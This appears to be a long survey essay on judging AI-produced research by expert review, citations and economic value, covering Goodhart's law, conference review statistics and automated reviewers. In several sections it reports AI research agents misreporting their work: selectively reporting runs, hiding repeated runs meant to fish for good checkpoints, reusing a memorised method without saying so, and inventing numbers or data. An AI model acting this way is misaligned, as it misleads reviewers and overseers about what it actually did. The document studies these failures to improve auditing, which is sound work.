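# Judging AI-produced research by expert review, citations and economic value

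## What is measured, and why every measure comes under pressure

Research evaluation means deciding which research deserves publication, money, attention or use. It is commonly done in three ways: experts read the work and score it, databases count how often later papers cite it, and economists, investors or patent owners ask what the result earned or saved in use. These methods developed for research that people wrote, at the speed people write. AI research systems, meaning software that carries out some or all of the steps from research question to written result, now produce papers, proofs and designs too. Some of that output is excellent. In May 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about unit distances in the plane, one of several cases that *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) presents. Nobody has time to read much of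 the rest closely.

Evaluators want to know the worth of a piece of research, meaning how much it adds to knowledge or welfare. They cannot observe this directly, so they use measurable proxies, such as review scores, citation counts and revenue, which they expect to rise and fall with worth.

### The load on reviewers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, posts its submissions and reviews publicly, which makes its reviewing load easy to measure. ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 review process counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers (ICLR, 2026). The next year's conference drew about twice as many submissions. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that 40,458 submissions to ICLR 2027 had received 125,048 reviews by early November 2026.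 Assuming three hours per review, this first round of reviewing at one conference took about 375,000 hours, or 188 working years. Even at half that time per review, the total would be more than ninety working years.

It is harder to say how much of this growth comes from AI. Arbuzov and colleagues call AI writing tools a common explanation but say their data don't test it. The most direct evidence comes from Pangram Labs, which ran a detector for AI-written text on the ICLR 2026 papers and reviews. According to a summary on daily.dev, 1% of manuscripts and 21% of reviews were written entirely by AI, and 9% of manuscripts contained more than half AI text. So in late 2025, entirely AI-written text was more common in reviews than in papers. These figures predate the doubling, and the detector only identifies who wrote the text. It would miss a paper if AI designed and ran every experiment but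 a human wrote the prose.

Some manuscripts reach reviewers in the form of a paper but without completed experiments. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists twenty ICLR 2027 submissions with blanks or "TBD" in place of results, or with notes admitting that the reported values were placeholders awaiting real measurements. Shah adds that this does not establish AI involvement or intent to deceive.

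### Four questions about a result

Asking whether research is good combines at least four questions: whether the result is correct, whether it is new, whether it matters to other researchers, and whether it matters to society.

Correctness means that a proof has no gap, or that an experiment took place and would give the same result if repeated. The difficulty of checking this varies enormously between fields, and the hours a check takes are a poor guide to it. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) defines an effective cost of verification, c/κ, where c is the cost of a check and κ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how decisive the check is. A mathematical proof may take 100 hours to read, but reading it nearly settles whether it is correct, so κ is close to 1 and the effective cost is about 100 hours. A simulation may take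 only ten hours to re-run, but if the simulator captures little of the real mechanism, κ might be 0.1, which also gives an effective cost of 100 hours.

Being both correct and new is a low bar for research. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) points out that anyone can combine a few well-known facts into one nobody has written down before, and that the hard part is finding a result that is interesting and important. Software can check a formal proof line by line, but the check doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Importance is also partly a matter of taste. RAND notes that researchers judge one another's work by its beauty and by whether the topic is in fashion.

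Research can be important for its scientific impact or its practical impact. Scientific impact is the effect on other researchers, roughly how much further good research a result makes possible. Practical impact is the effect on everyone else. The founding papers of string theory are a plausible example of large scientific impact with next to no practical impact so far, and a clinical trial of a drug whose chemistry is already understood is an example of the reverse. This definition of scientific impact is circular, because someone also has to judge whether the further research is good, and a community can spend years on follow-up papers that lead nowhere. Practical impact can also be negative, as it was for leaded petrol.

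*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, proposes another list of criteria for scoring such work: novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance (the record of how a result came about). It is sensible to require provenance from a machine. But putting all impact under one heading hides the distinction that matters most when citations and money are the evidence, which is that citations come from researchers while money mostly comes from elsewhere.

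The only dependable test of either kind of impact is to wait and see what people do with the result. A historian of science can wait, but a conference has only a few months. Developers training an AI research system have far less time, because training means scoring the system's attempt, adjusting the system and repeating this many times. They can't wait for the results of a clinical trial before each adjustment, so they use a proxy that gives them a score immediately.

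### Three signals and their timetable

Expert review is the earliest measure, available within weeks. A handful of researchers spend time reading the work, commenting on it and scoring it. They assess its correctness and novelty, and guess at its scientific impact. But their review guarantees less about correctness than outsiders tend to assume. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) classified ICLR submissions by their abstracts and found that only about 12% rest on proofs, which a reader can in principle check by reading. Others rest on benchmark results, which the conference does not re-run. A reviewer of such a paper can judge whether the reported numbers would support the claim, but usually has to take the numbers on trust.

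Citations accumulate over years. Later authors produce them in the course of writing their own papers, so an evaluator needs little more than a database query to collect them, and simple measures such as the h-index reduce an author's whole record to one number. Citations are relevant to scientific impact but are weak evidence of correctness, since authors also cite work to attack it or because everyone else cites it. A citation also no longer guarantees that anyone opened the cited work. ICLR found many 2026 submissions with references to documents that do not exist, and rejected every paper where its chairs confirmed the problem. Jeannot also worries about a closed loop in which AI systems write, review and cite the papers.

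Economic value often appears later still, and much good research never produces any. It comes from buyers, licensees and users. A firm's revenue is easy to add up, but it is hard to work out how much of it came from one result, because that requires an estimate of what would have happened without the result. Economic value measures practical impact imperfectly, because private value (what the owner of a result earns from it) can differ greatly from social value (what everyone together gains from it). For example, chlorofluorocarbons sold well for decades while they damaged the ozone layer, and a free dataset may save thousands of laboratories a year's work while earning its makers nothing.

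### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Each of these proxies works tolerably until people start optimizing for it. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The same paper shows that the damage depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. With some error distributions it stays mild, while with others the very highest scorers tend to be worse the higher they score.

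David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which call for different remedies. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises each mechanism in one line.

In the **regressional** variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy is worth plus noise, so selecting the top scorers partly selects for luck, even if no one cheats. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference with the reviewer disagreement of ICLR 2027, where two ratings of the same paper correlate at only 0.19, and accepted the top 32% by average rating. Of the accepted papers, 41% did not belong in the top 32% by quality. "Quality" here means whatever a paper's reviewers have in common, and since reviewers can share a mistake, the ratings may well track worth less closely than they track quality in this sense. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat,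 because an evaluator who knows how noisy a score is can discount high scores accordingly.

In the **extremal** variant, the proxy tracks worth over the usual range but not far outside it. Among researchers who publish two to six papers a year, those who publish more may well contribute more. But as Jeannot remarks, a hiring panel can learn nothing about scientific quality from an output of fifty AI-assisted papers a year. This variant is harder to anticipate because all the evidence for the proxy comes from the range where it worked.

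A measure can fail for a **causal** reason. The proxy and worth move together because something else drives both, so raising the proxy does not raise worth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but learning to write long answers does not by itself make a system more informative. The equivalent in research is polished writing. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) compared ICLR reviewers who had scored the same paper and found that, at equal marks for soundness and contribution, one extra point for presentation went with an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher in 2024 and 2025. Part of that could be a halo effect, in which a reviewer who likes a paper marks everything up. Still, clear prose used to be some evidence of a careful author, and a language model can now produce it without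 that care.

In **adversarial** manipulation, someone works out how the proxy operates and exploits it. In 2024, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, tested an AI assistant that helped authors comply with its submission checklist. You et al. report that compliance improved, but that fabricated justifications could fool the assistant. A cruder case followed at ICLR 2026, after a malicious user leaked the identities of authors and reviewers. There were reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers restored all scores to what they were before the discussion period.

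*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial effects out of its 2022 experiments on the grounds that its models were too weak to produce them, and warned against extrapolating its results to stronger models. Models have since become much stronger. Even without intent to deceive, AI raises optimisation pressure, which is how hard authors or systems search for outputs that score well on a proxy. A human author might revise a paper five times before submitting it, while a system with access to an automated score can write a thousand versions and keep the one that scores highest. That version can score well by exploiting flaws in the scoring as easily as by being better research.

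### Why volume adds to the pressure

You and colleagues connect the flood of papers to the temptation to game the measures. They define verification pressure as

Λ = (claims arriving × effective cost of checking one) / capacity for checking.

When Λ is at most 1, the community can check every claim. Above 1, in the model, it checks a share 1/Λ and judges the rest by proxy. A venue with 1,000 claims a year, an effective checking time of 10 hours per claim and 5,000 hours of checking capacity has a Λ of 2, so it checks half the claims. If the number of claims doubles and capacity stays the same, it checks a quarter of them.

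Authors then respond by changing where they put their effort. In the model, each researcher divides a fixed amount of effort between making the work true and making it look good, and looking good only helps where nobody checks. As the share of work that is checked falls, or as tools make it easier to make work look good, researchers shift effort toward appearance, and past a certain point their best choice is to put no effort into truth. That point does not depend on how reliable the venue's decisions currently are, so a conference with an excellent record can already be past it. This is the paper's most interesting claim, but also the one that depends most on its assumptions. The researchers in the model care only about their score and face no penalty when a check catches them. Real researchers have reputations and some curiosity, and ICLR does penalize them by rejecting papers with invented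 references outright. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which models AI research and peer review adapting to each other, is more cautious about the same feedback loop, calling it plausible and listing measurements still needed to connect its parts. The direction of the effect seems right, but its size is unknown.

### Two senses of "iterative"

An evaluator who accepts all this has two different things to keep revising, and the word "iterative" gets used for both.

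An evaluator's estimate of a single work should change as evidence arrives. Suppose a system writes a paper in September. By November it has three reviews, two lukewarm and one enthusiastic, and a sensible evaluator tentatively rates it slightly above average. Two years later it has forty citations, mostly from groups with no tie to the producer, and the estimate goes up. In year six a company licenses the method, or an independent laboratory fails to reproduce it, and the estimate changes again. The evaluator never needs to treat the estimate as final, and should hold the early opinion weakly enough for later evidence to overturn it.

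The measure itself may also need to change. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for some years gave computer-vision researchers an easy and fairly decisive way to check one another's claims. According to You et al., it stopped doing so once scores bunched near the top and people gamed the test, and the field needed another measure. ICLR made a similar revision in response to invented references. The organisers added software that looks up every reference, and because it raised many false alarms, they had at least three people examine each flagged paper.

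Revising a measure creates problems of its own. ICLR 2027 went from six rating levels to four, and from about four reviews per paper to about three. Arbuzov and colleagues interpret this as a response to load rather than to gaming. In their simulation, the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell by 5.4 percentage points from 2026 to 2027. The new scale and the smaller number of reviews accounted for 4.7 of those points, and noisier opinions for only 0.7. A change of scale also complicates the running estimate for any single work, because a 6 from 2025 and a 3 from 2027 are on different scales, and whoever combines them has to know which scale each score used.

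## Running an expert review of AI research

To run an expert review, an evaluator chooses reviewers, decides whether to tell them that an AI system wrote the paper, writes a rubric, gives them the materials, collects their scores, and measures how much they agree. Conferences have done most of this for decades. AI research changes some of the choices because an AI system can produce hundreds of papers and can keep a complete record of what it did, which few human researchers do.

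### Choosing the papers and the reviewers

Someone has to choose the papers before choosing the reviewers, and the choice of papers can decide the result. Generating a paper is cheap. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many papers to blind review, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest.

The AI Scientist shows how much the selection matters. The system, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, generates ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes the papers. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report submitting three of its manuscripts to an ICLR 2025 workshop that welcomed negative results. Two fell below the average acceptance threshold, but reviewers gave the third scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above. The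 organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team itself judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

No human edited the manuscripts, but people picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues reply that without this filtering, the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but the test still measured only the system's best work. To measure its typical work, an evaluator should draw a random sample of everything the system produced or have the developer register each run before it starts.

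Choosing reviewers involves a trade-off between expertise and distance from the work. Large conferences use software to match papers to reviewers, who are often inexperienced or from a neighbouring specialty. Kirgis and colleagues went to the other extreme with what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing time to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original submissions, and had spent months on the same question, then graded the results. Their own findings were not yet online, so the agent could not have copied them.

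They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering without trouble, but they had dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed. An ordinary reviewer might have caught this too, but would have been less likely to know which abandoned hypotheses deserved a better test.

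Each expert review took days, and two papers are a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. The graders also had a stake in the result, because they had already answered the question their own way. A reasonable compromise for most evaluators is a panel with one reviewer who has worked on the exact question and two or more who know the field but have no rival answer to defend.

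### Whether to tell reviewers that an AI wrote it

Blinding is useful because some reviewers will mark a paper down, or up, if they know a machine wrote it. It also puts AI papers through the same process as human ones, which makes the scores comparable. The AI Scientist team partly blinded the workshop's reviewers, who knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. Knowing this may make reviewers more suspicious, but of human and machine papers alike.

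The case against blinding is that reviewers who know the author is an AI can look for the mistakes AI systems typically make. One such mistake is inventing a number without knowing it. Human researchers rarely do this, so reviewers rarely check for it. Blinding also conflicts with giving reviewers the system's logs, since they could tell from the logs that the author is an AI.

An evaluator can get most of the benefits of both blind review and access to the code and logs by reviewing in two stages. Reviewers first score the paper alone, without knowing who wrote it. They then receive the code and logs, learn who the author is, and score the paper again. If the second score is lower, the reviewer's written reasons should show whether the drop came from something in the logs or only from learning that an AI wrote the paper.

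### Writing the rubric

A rubric lists what reviewers should score. The main choice is between one overall score and several separate ones, and the evidence favours separate scores. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, re-examined the 2014 NeurIPS conference, which they had chaired. Reviewers received instructions about quality, clarity, originality and significance, but gave each paper one overall score from 1 to 10. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers disagreed partly because they weighted the four criteria differently. They recommend that reviewers score each criterion and that the programme committee decide how to combine the scores.

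The two shadow evaluations used a rubric with separate scores for originality, quality, significance and clarity. The paper about personas got 3 out of 4 for originality, 2 for quality, 2 for significance and 1 for clarity. A single low overall score would have hidden that its reviewer saw something original in it.

For AI work, the rubric should also score the idea separately from the results of carrying it out. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford tested the difference in two studies. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than a hundred natural language processing researchers to write research ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over a hundred hours carrying out a randomly assigned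 idea and wrote a short paper about it, which other experts scored blind. After execution, scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every criterion, including novelty, and the AI ideas lost their lead.

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated research, lists this weakening among the field's recurring problems. One likely reason is that an untried idea can look novel when others have considered it and seen that it would not work. A reviewer who has only the proposal cannot easily tell whether this has happened. Both of Si's studies used models that are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the reason for scoring ideas and results separately still holds.

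The rubric can have reviewers check correctness claim by claim. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* describes a test of Kosmos, an AI research system, in which scientists marked 102 statements from three of its reports as supported or refuted. They found 79.4% supported. This percentage is more useful than a soundness score of, say, 3 out of 4, because readers learn from it how often to expect a false statement. But every statement counts the same, so a report with nine correct background statements and one false conclusion would score 90%.

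### Handing over code and logs

A paper is a summary, and its author chooses what to leave out. Reviewers mostly rely on a human author's training and reputation to prevent misleading omissions. With an AI research system, they can ask for the code and a log of each experiment the system ran and each decision it made.

An early version of the AI Scientist shows why a reviewer would want the experiment's output. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, set it to work on recommendation algorithms that use less energy. Coding errors stopped five of the twelve experiments. Another reported better accuracy but used more computing resources, even though the goal was to save energy. Four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. Some faults were visible in the text,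 such as a section that read only "Conclusions Here", but the invented numbers would have been harder to spot without the experiment's output. The system ran on a language model from May 2024, so these failure rates do not describe current systems.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, for four subtler faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the experiments that came out well. To keep the systems from relying on remembered answers, they invented a task that exists nowhere on the internet, in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes.

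They designed each test so that the fault would leave a trace. For leakage, they flipped a fifth or more of the test labels at random. With a fifth flipped, a method that hasn't seen the test labels can't expect to score above about 80%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen them. Neither system had. But both sometimes invented their own data, or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the paper. Both also used test scores to help choose which experiments to report. If a system tries forty variants of a method and reports only the one with the highest test score, that score is partly luck, and a reviewer can't tell without the log because the paper leaves out the other thirty-nine results.

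Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to judge whether a piece of work contained such a fault. It was right 51% of the time with only the paper and 74% with the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* gives 53.7% and 81.5% for what appears to be a later version of the audit. Half the cases in the later dataset were faulty, so with only the paper the model did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Even with the logs and code, it was wrong in nearly one case in five. A good human reviewer might get more out of the paper alone, but wouldn't be able to see the thirty-nine missing experiments either.

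Reviewers can also use logs to check whether a write-up reports the size of a gain accurately. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and some of the gain came from changes outside the task's scope. Correcting for both lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

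The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). It mentioned them in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had evidently memorised in training, and did not say so. The record of its work showed it searching the supplied code for the method's name, which helped to settle novelty as well as correctness.

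Not every agent misreports its work. Kirgis and colleagues went through their agents' raw logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. The graders could not have established this from the papers either.

A six-day run produces far more material than any reviewer will read, so evaluators need a way to narrow it down. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes one such method, which the organisers of STAI-X 2026, a machine-learning conference, tried on 36 papers. Authors filled in a checklist for every experimental figure and table, including how long the code should take to run. An AI agent then ran the code and compared the output with the paper. Human reviewers approved each issue before it went to the authors, and later decided whether the reply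 had resolved it.

This seems a good division of labour. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals and repeatedly credited AI reviewers with finding discrepancies in the code. One remarked that no other reviewer could have found a particular problem from the manuscript alone. Language models can take over more of the review, but the results are less certain.

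An evaluator short of time should at least check whether the code produces the numbers in the paper. Scripps AI Enablement summarises an audit of 15 papers from each of five research systems. For the system that did worst on this check, auditors could verify the reported scores in only 42% of papers. The share of papers whose code matched the described method ranged from 20% to 80% across the five systems. An independent team should repeat the audit, because it was part of the work on ScientistOne, another research system, which got the best results.

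### Collecting scores and measuring agreement

Reviewers should write down their scores before they see anyone else's. Otherwise they shift toward the first or most senior opinion, and three reviews provide only as much information as one or two. Reviewers should also record how sure they are, because a 5 from someone who "could easily be persuaded otherwise" differs from a 5 from someone who checked every step.

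NeurIPS has twice measured how much three independent opinions are worth. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. That time the committees did not know that another committee was reviewing the same papers.

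| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Accept/reject decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected difference if committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The raw disagreement rate makes the committees look more consistent than they were. Two committees that each accept a share p of papers by lottery will disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. The actual committees disagreed on 23.0%, so they removed about a third of the disagreement expected by chance. If 95% of papers deserve rejection, two careless reviewers who reject everything will agree perfectly, so an evaluator should always compare agreement with the level expected by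 chance.

A different committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. The 2014 experiment was small, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range for the share that would still have been accepted at 38% to a little over 60%. The result was almost the same in the larger 2021 experiment, although the conference had grown more than fivefold. So these experiments give no sign that growth alone made decisions more arbitrary up to 2021.

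In 2021, the two committees agreed least about the very best papers. One picked 29 papers for the conference's special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists. Discussion among reviewers barely raised the correlation between the committees, from 0.575 to 0.586. In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite conclusions, so unanimity in a small panel is weaker evidence than it seems.

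Recording uncertainty proved useful. The area chairs, who make the recommendations, could flag a decision that might go the other way. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0% when they counted certain pairs of opposite decisions as consistent because a chair had flagged one of the two. Many of the conflicts were therefore over papers that a chair already considered borderline.

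More reviewers help, by an amount that a standard formula from psychometrics predicts. If two single reviews of a paper correlate at r, then the average of k reviews correlates with the average of k fresh ones at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With the ICLR 2027 figure of r = 0.19, three reviews give a reliability of 0.41 and ten give 0.70. If r were 0.5, three reviews would give 0.75.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated r at about 0.5 for 2014. They split each score into a part common to all reviewers of the paper, a part for the reviewer's general harshness, and a part for that reviewer's opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness, common judgment and personal opinion contributed equally to the scores. Their estimate may be too high, because with r at 0.5 the two committees' average scores should have correlated at 0.75 or more. They correlated at 0.55, which suggests that r was nearer 0.3.

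### Do reviewers pick the papers that matter later?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers for having long reference lists. The committees would agree every time and select nothing of value. So in 2021 Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with the citations the papers had received in seven years. They put citations on a logarithmic scale to keep a few famous papers from dominating the comparison.

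Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers had also ticked a box to say whether the paper might have a major impact, and their answers correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel surer about a clearly explained paper, which later readers also find easier to use and cite.

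Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22 between the papers' review scores and their citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

That conclusion is plausible, but the correlation is near zero partly because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of its two variables hardly varies. Citations also measure a paper's worth imperfectly. Still, a committee that could reliably recognise important work would have produced a correlation higher than 0.05. An evaluator can reasonably use expert review to discard weak AI papers, but should trust its ranking of the rest much less.

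### How expert review goes wrong

A hurried reviewer can mistake polish for substance. Beel and colleagues found faults in the AI Scientist's papers, but warned that a superficial reader might struggle to tell them from human ones. One sign of this problem is a large drop in the soundness score between the paper-only stage and the stage with code and logs. Another is that all the scores rise and fall with presentation. An evaluator can test for it directly by giving some reviewers a version of the paper rewritten in plain prose, with the same results, and comparing the scores.

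Reviewers can also err the other way and score an unfamiliar idea too low. They have no ready standard for it, find more to object to, and may mark it down mostly out of discomfort. The usual signs are a split panel, or a high mark for originality alongside a low overall score and low confidence. High citation counts years after a rejection can be another sign. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted that year, though nobody has established that it was rejected for being unfamiliar.

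Pushing reviewers toward consensus would make this worse. Cortes and Lawrence argue that inconsistent mistakes are preferable to consistent ones, because then no type of paper loses every time. An evaluator can therefore reconsider any paper that one reviewer strongly supports, even if its average score is low. In the NeurIPS experiments, a paper reviewed by two committees was similarly accepted if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw.

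Reviews can show signs that reviewers are overloaded. In 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter, gave higher scores and came with lower confidence. Tired reviewers are apparently more lenient, which is a problem when papers cost almost nothing to produce. Organisers can easily log whether a review is late, how long it is and how confident the reviewer was, so they can spot the pattern while there is still time to find another reviewer. In 2014 the organisers also limited each reviewer to five papers.

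The hardest results to review are those that no available expert can follow. Sometimes the problem is the writing. David Africa, who graded the personas paper for Kirgis and colleagues, called it "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring" what the agent had done. The organisers had already made both agents rewrite their papers for readability, and the papers still got 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. In other cases the prose is fine but the argument is too long or too strange. Reviewers then tend to summarise the introduction, ask about minor points, and give a middling score with low confidence. The average of such scores looks like a mild opinion of the work, even though nobody has assessed it. The evaluator should record "not assessed" and ask the producer for a simpler account, or for the argument in pieces that different specialists can check.

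In mathematics, reviewers can sometimes avoid checking a proof themselves. If the author, human or machine, writes it in a formal language, a program can check every step. A reviewer still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says it means, but this takes far less time than reading the proof. People also still have to judge the result's importance. Mathematicians cared about the 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture because the question had been open for so long, and a reviewer has to know that history to see why the result matters.

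## Automated reviewers as stand-ins for experts

A careful expert review can take days, while an AI research system can write a paper in hours. FARS, a system that Kong and colleagues survey, produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or one every 2.3 hours. *From Months to Days*, a paper from the United Nations University, reports that organisers there considered recruiting more reviewers, allowing more time and lowering their standards, but judged all three ineffective and built a system of AI reviewers instead. An automated reviewer is a language model that reads a paper and gives a score or a verdict. Each review costs only a few dollars, even with a strong model.

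### Measuring agreement with people

No dataset records papers' true worth, so developers test automated reviewers against human scores. They usually report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the papers in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Human reviewers disagree with each other, so this figure means little without the correlation between two human reviewers for comparison.

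The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online tool, looks up related work, scores a paper on seven criteria such as originality and soundness, and combines the seven scores into one. Its developers, Jiang and Ng, fitted the weights on 150 submissions to ICLR 2025 and tested the result on 147 others (*Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*). Scores from two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.41, and the tool's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with those of a single human reviewer. Jiang and Ng conclude that the tool is approaching human-level performance.

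Comparing the tool with a single human reviewer is fair, but a single reviewer is a low standard. Suppose each human score is a judgment that all reviewers share, plus personal noise. Since two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.41, a single reviewer correlates with the shared judgment at √0.41, or about 0.64. The tool correlates with a single reviewer at 0.42, so it correlates with the shared judgment at 0.42/0.64, or about 0.66. The average of three human reviewers would reach 0.82. Running the tool three times would gain much less, because it would repeat most of its mistakes. These figures support adding the tool to a panel of human reviewers, but not replacing the panel with it.

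The human baseline can also fall. If two humans' ratings of the same papers correlated at only 0.2, for example, a tool could match that baseline with much worse judgment.

Agreement looks similar in economics and social science. The Unjournal, an evaluation platform, pays experts to rate working papers from 0 to 100 on seven criteria and publishes the results. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro the same rubric and compared its ratings with the experts' on 45 papers. The model's overall ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.52. This figure is inflated because an average is less noisy than one person's score. The corrected correlation is 0.44, compared with 0.43 between pairs of human experts.

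The rank correlation does not capture two differences between GPT-5 Pro and the human reviewers. The model scored papers higher on average (80.6 compared with 74.2), and it gave the best and worst papers scores closer to the middle. Pearson correlation, which also reflects how far apart scores are, was only 0.34 between the model and the human average, compared with 0.57 between pairs of humans. These figures are imprecise because they come from 45 papers, but the gap matters to an evaluator looking for the few outstanding or terrible papers.

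Agreement also depends on the criterion. Human experts' ratings correlated at 0.40 on whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, but at only 0.18 on how much the paper advances knowledge and at about zero on open-science practices. If two experts barely agree on a criterion, a model's agreement with them is weak evidence that the model is right.

### Scoring papers from their abstracts

Much of the evidence comes from Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield. He uses the criteria of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels grade British university research from 1* to 4* for originality, significance and rigour. For *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models*, he graded 51 of his own papers and had ChatGPT grade each one 30 times. The average of GPT-3.5's 30 grades correlated with his own at 0.60 when the model was given most of the text, and at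 0.65 when it was given only the title and abstract. GPT-4o, a newer model, reached 0.67 with the title and abstract. The correlation was 0.46 with titles alone.

Thelwall suggests that the full text may confuse the model, while the abstract contains strong pointers to originality and significance. But an abstract has too little information for a proper assessment of rigour, and a title has almost none. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, including Thelwall, conclude that the models are guessing the score rather than evaluating the research. They compared three models' scores with a department's private ratings of 58 articles and found moderate agreement whether the models saw the abstract or the whole article, so the advantage of abstracts may be small or absent. One review based on an abstract listed details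 of the sample and data coding as missing, although the full article contained them.

The models also rarely gave low scores. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had the full PDF, it gave a score of 3 out of 4 in 95% of 1,740 attempts. Human reviewers thought one study was unlikely to be noteworthy beyond the place where it was done, but Gemini credited it with "international excellence". Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that papers present their own topics as important, and that a model relying on the text has little basis for a different judgement.

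Even if automated scores are guesses, they can be useful across large numbers of papers. Thelwall's *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 107,212 British articles across 34 fields. Its scores correlated positively with research quality in 33 fields. The correlation was stronger than for early citation counts in 26 fields and stronger than for long-term counts in 21, with physics the clearest exception. With a newer model, GPT-5 mini, the correlation with departments' average grades reached 0.905 in the best field.

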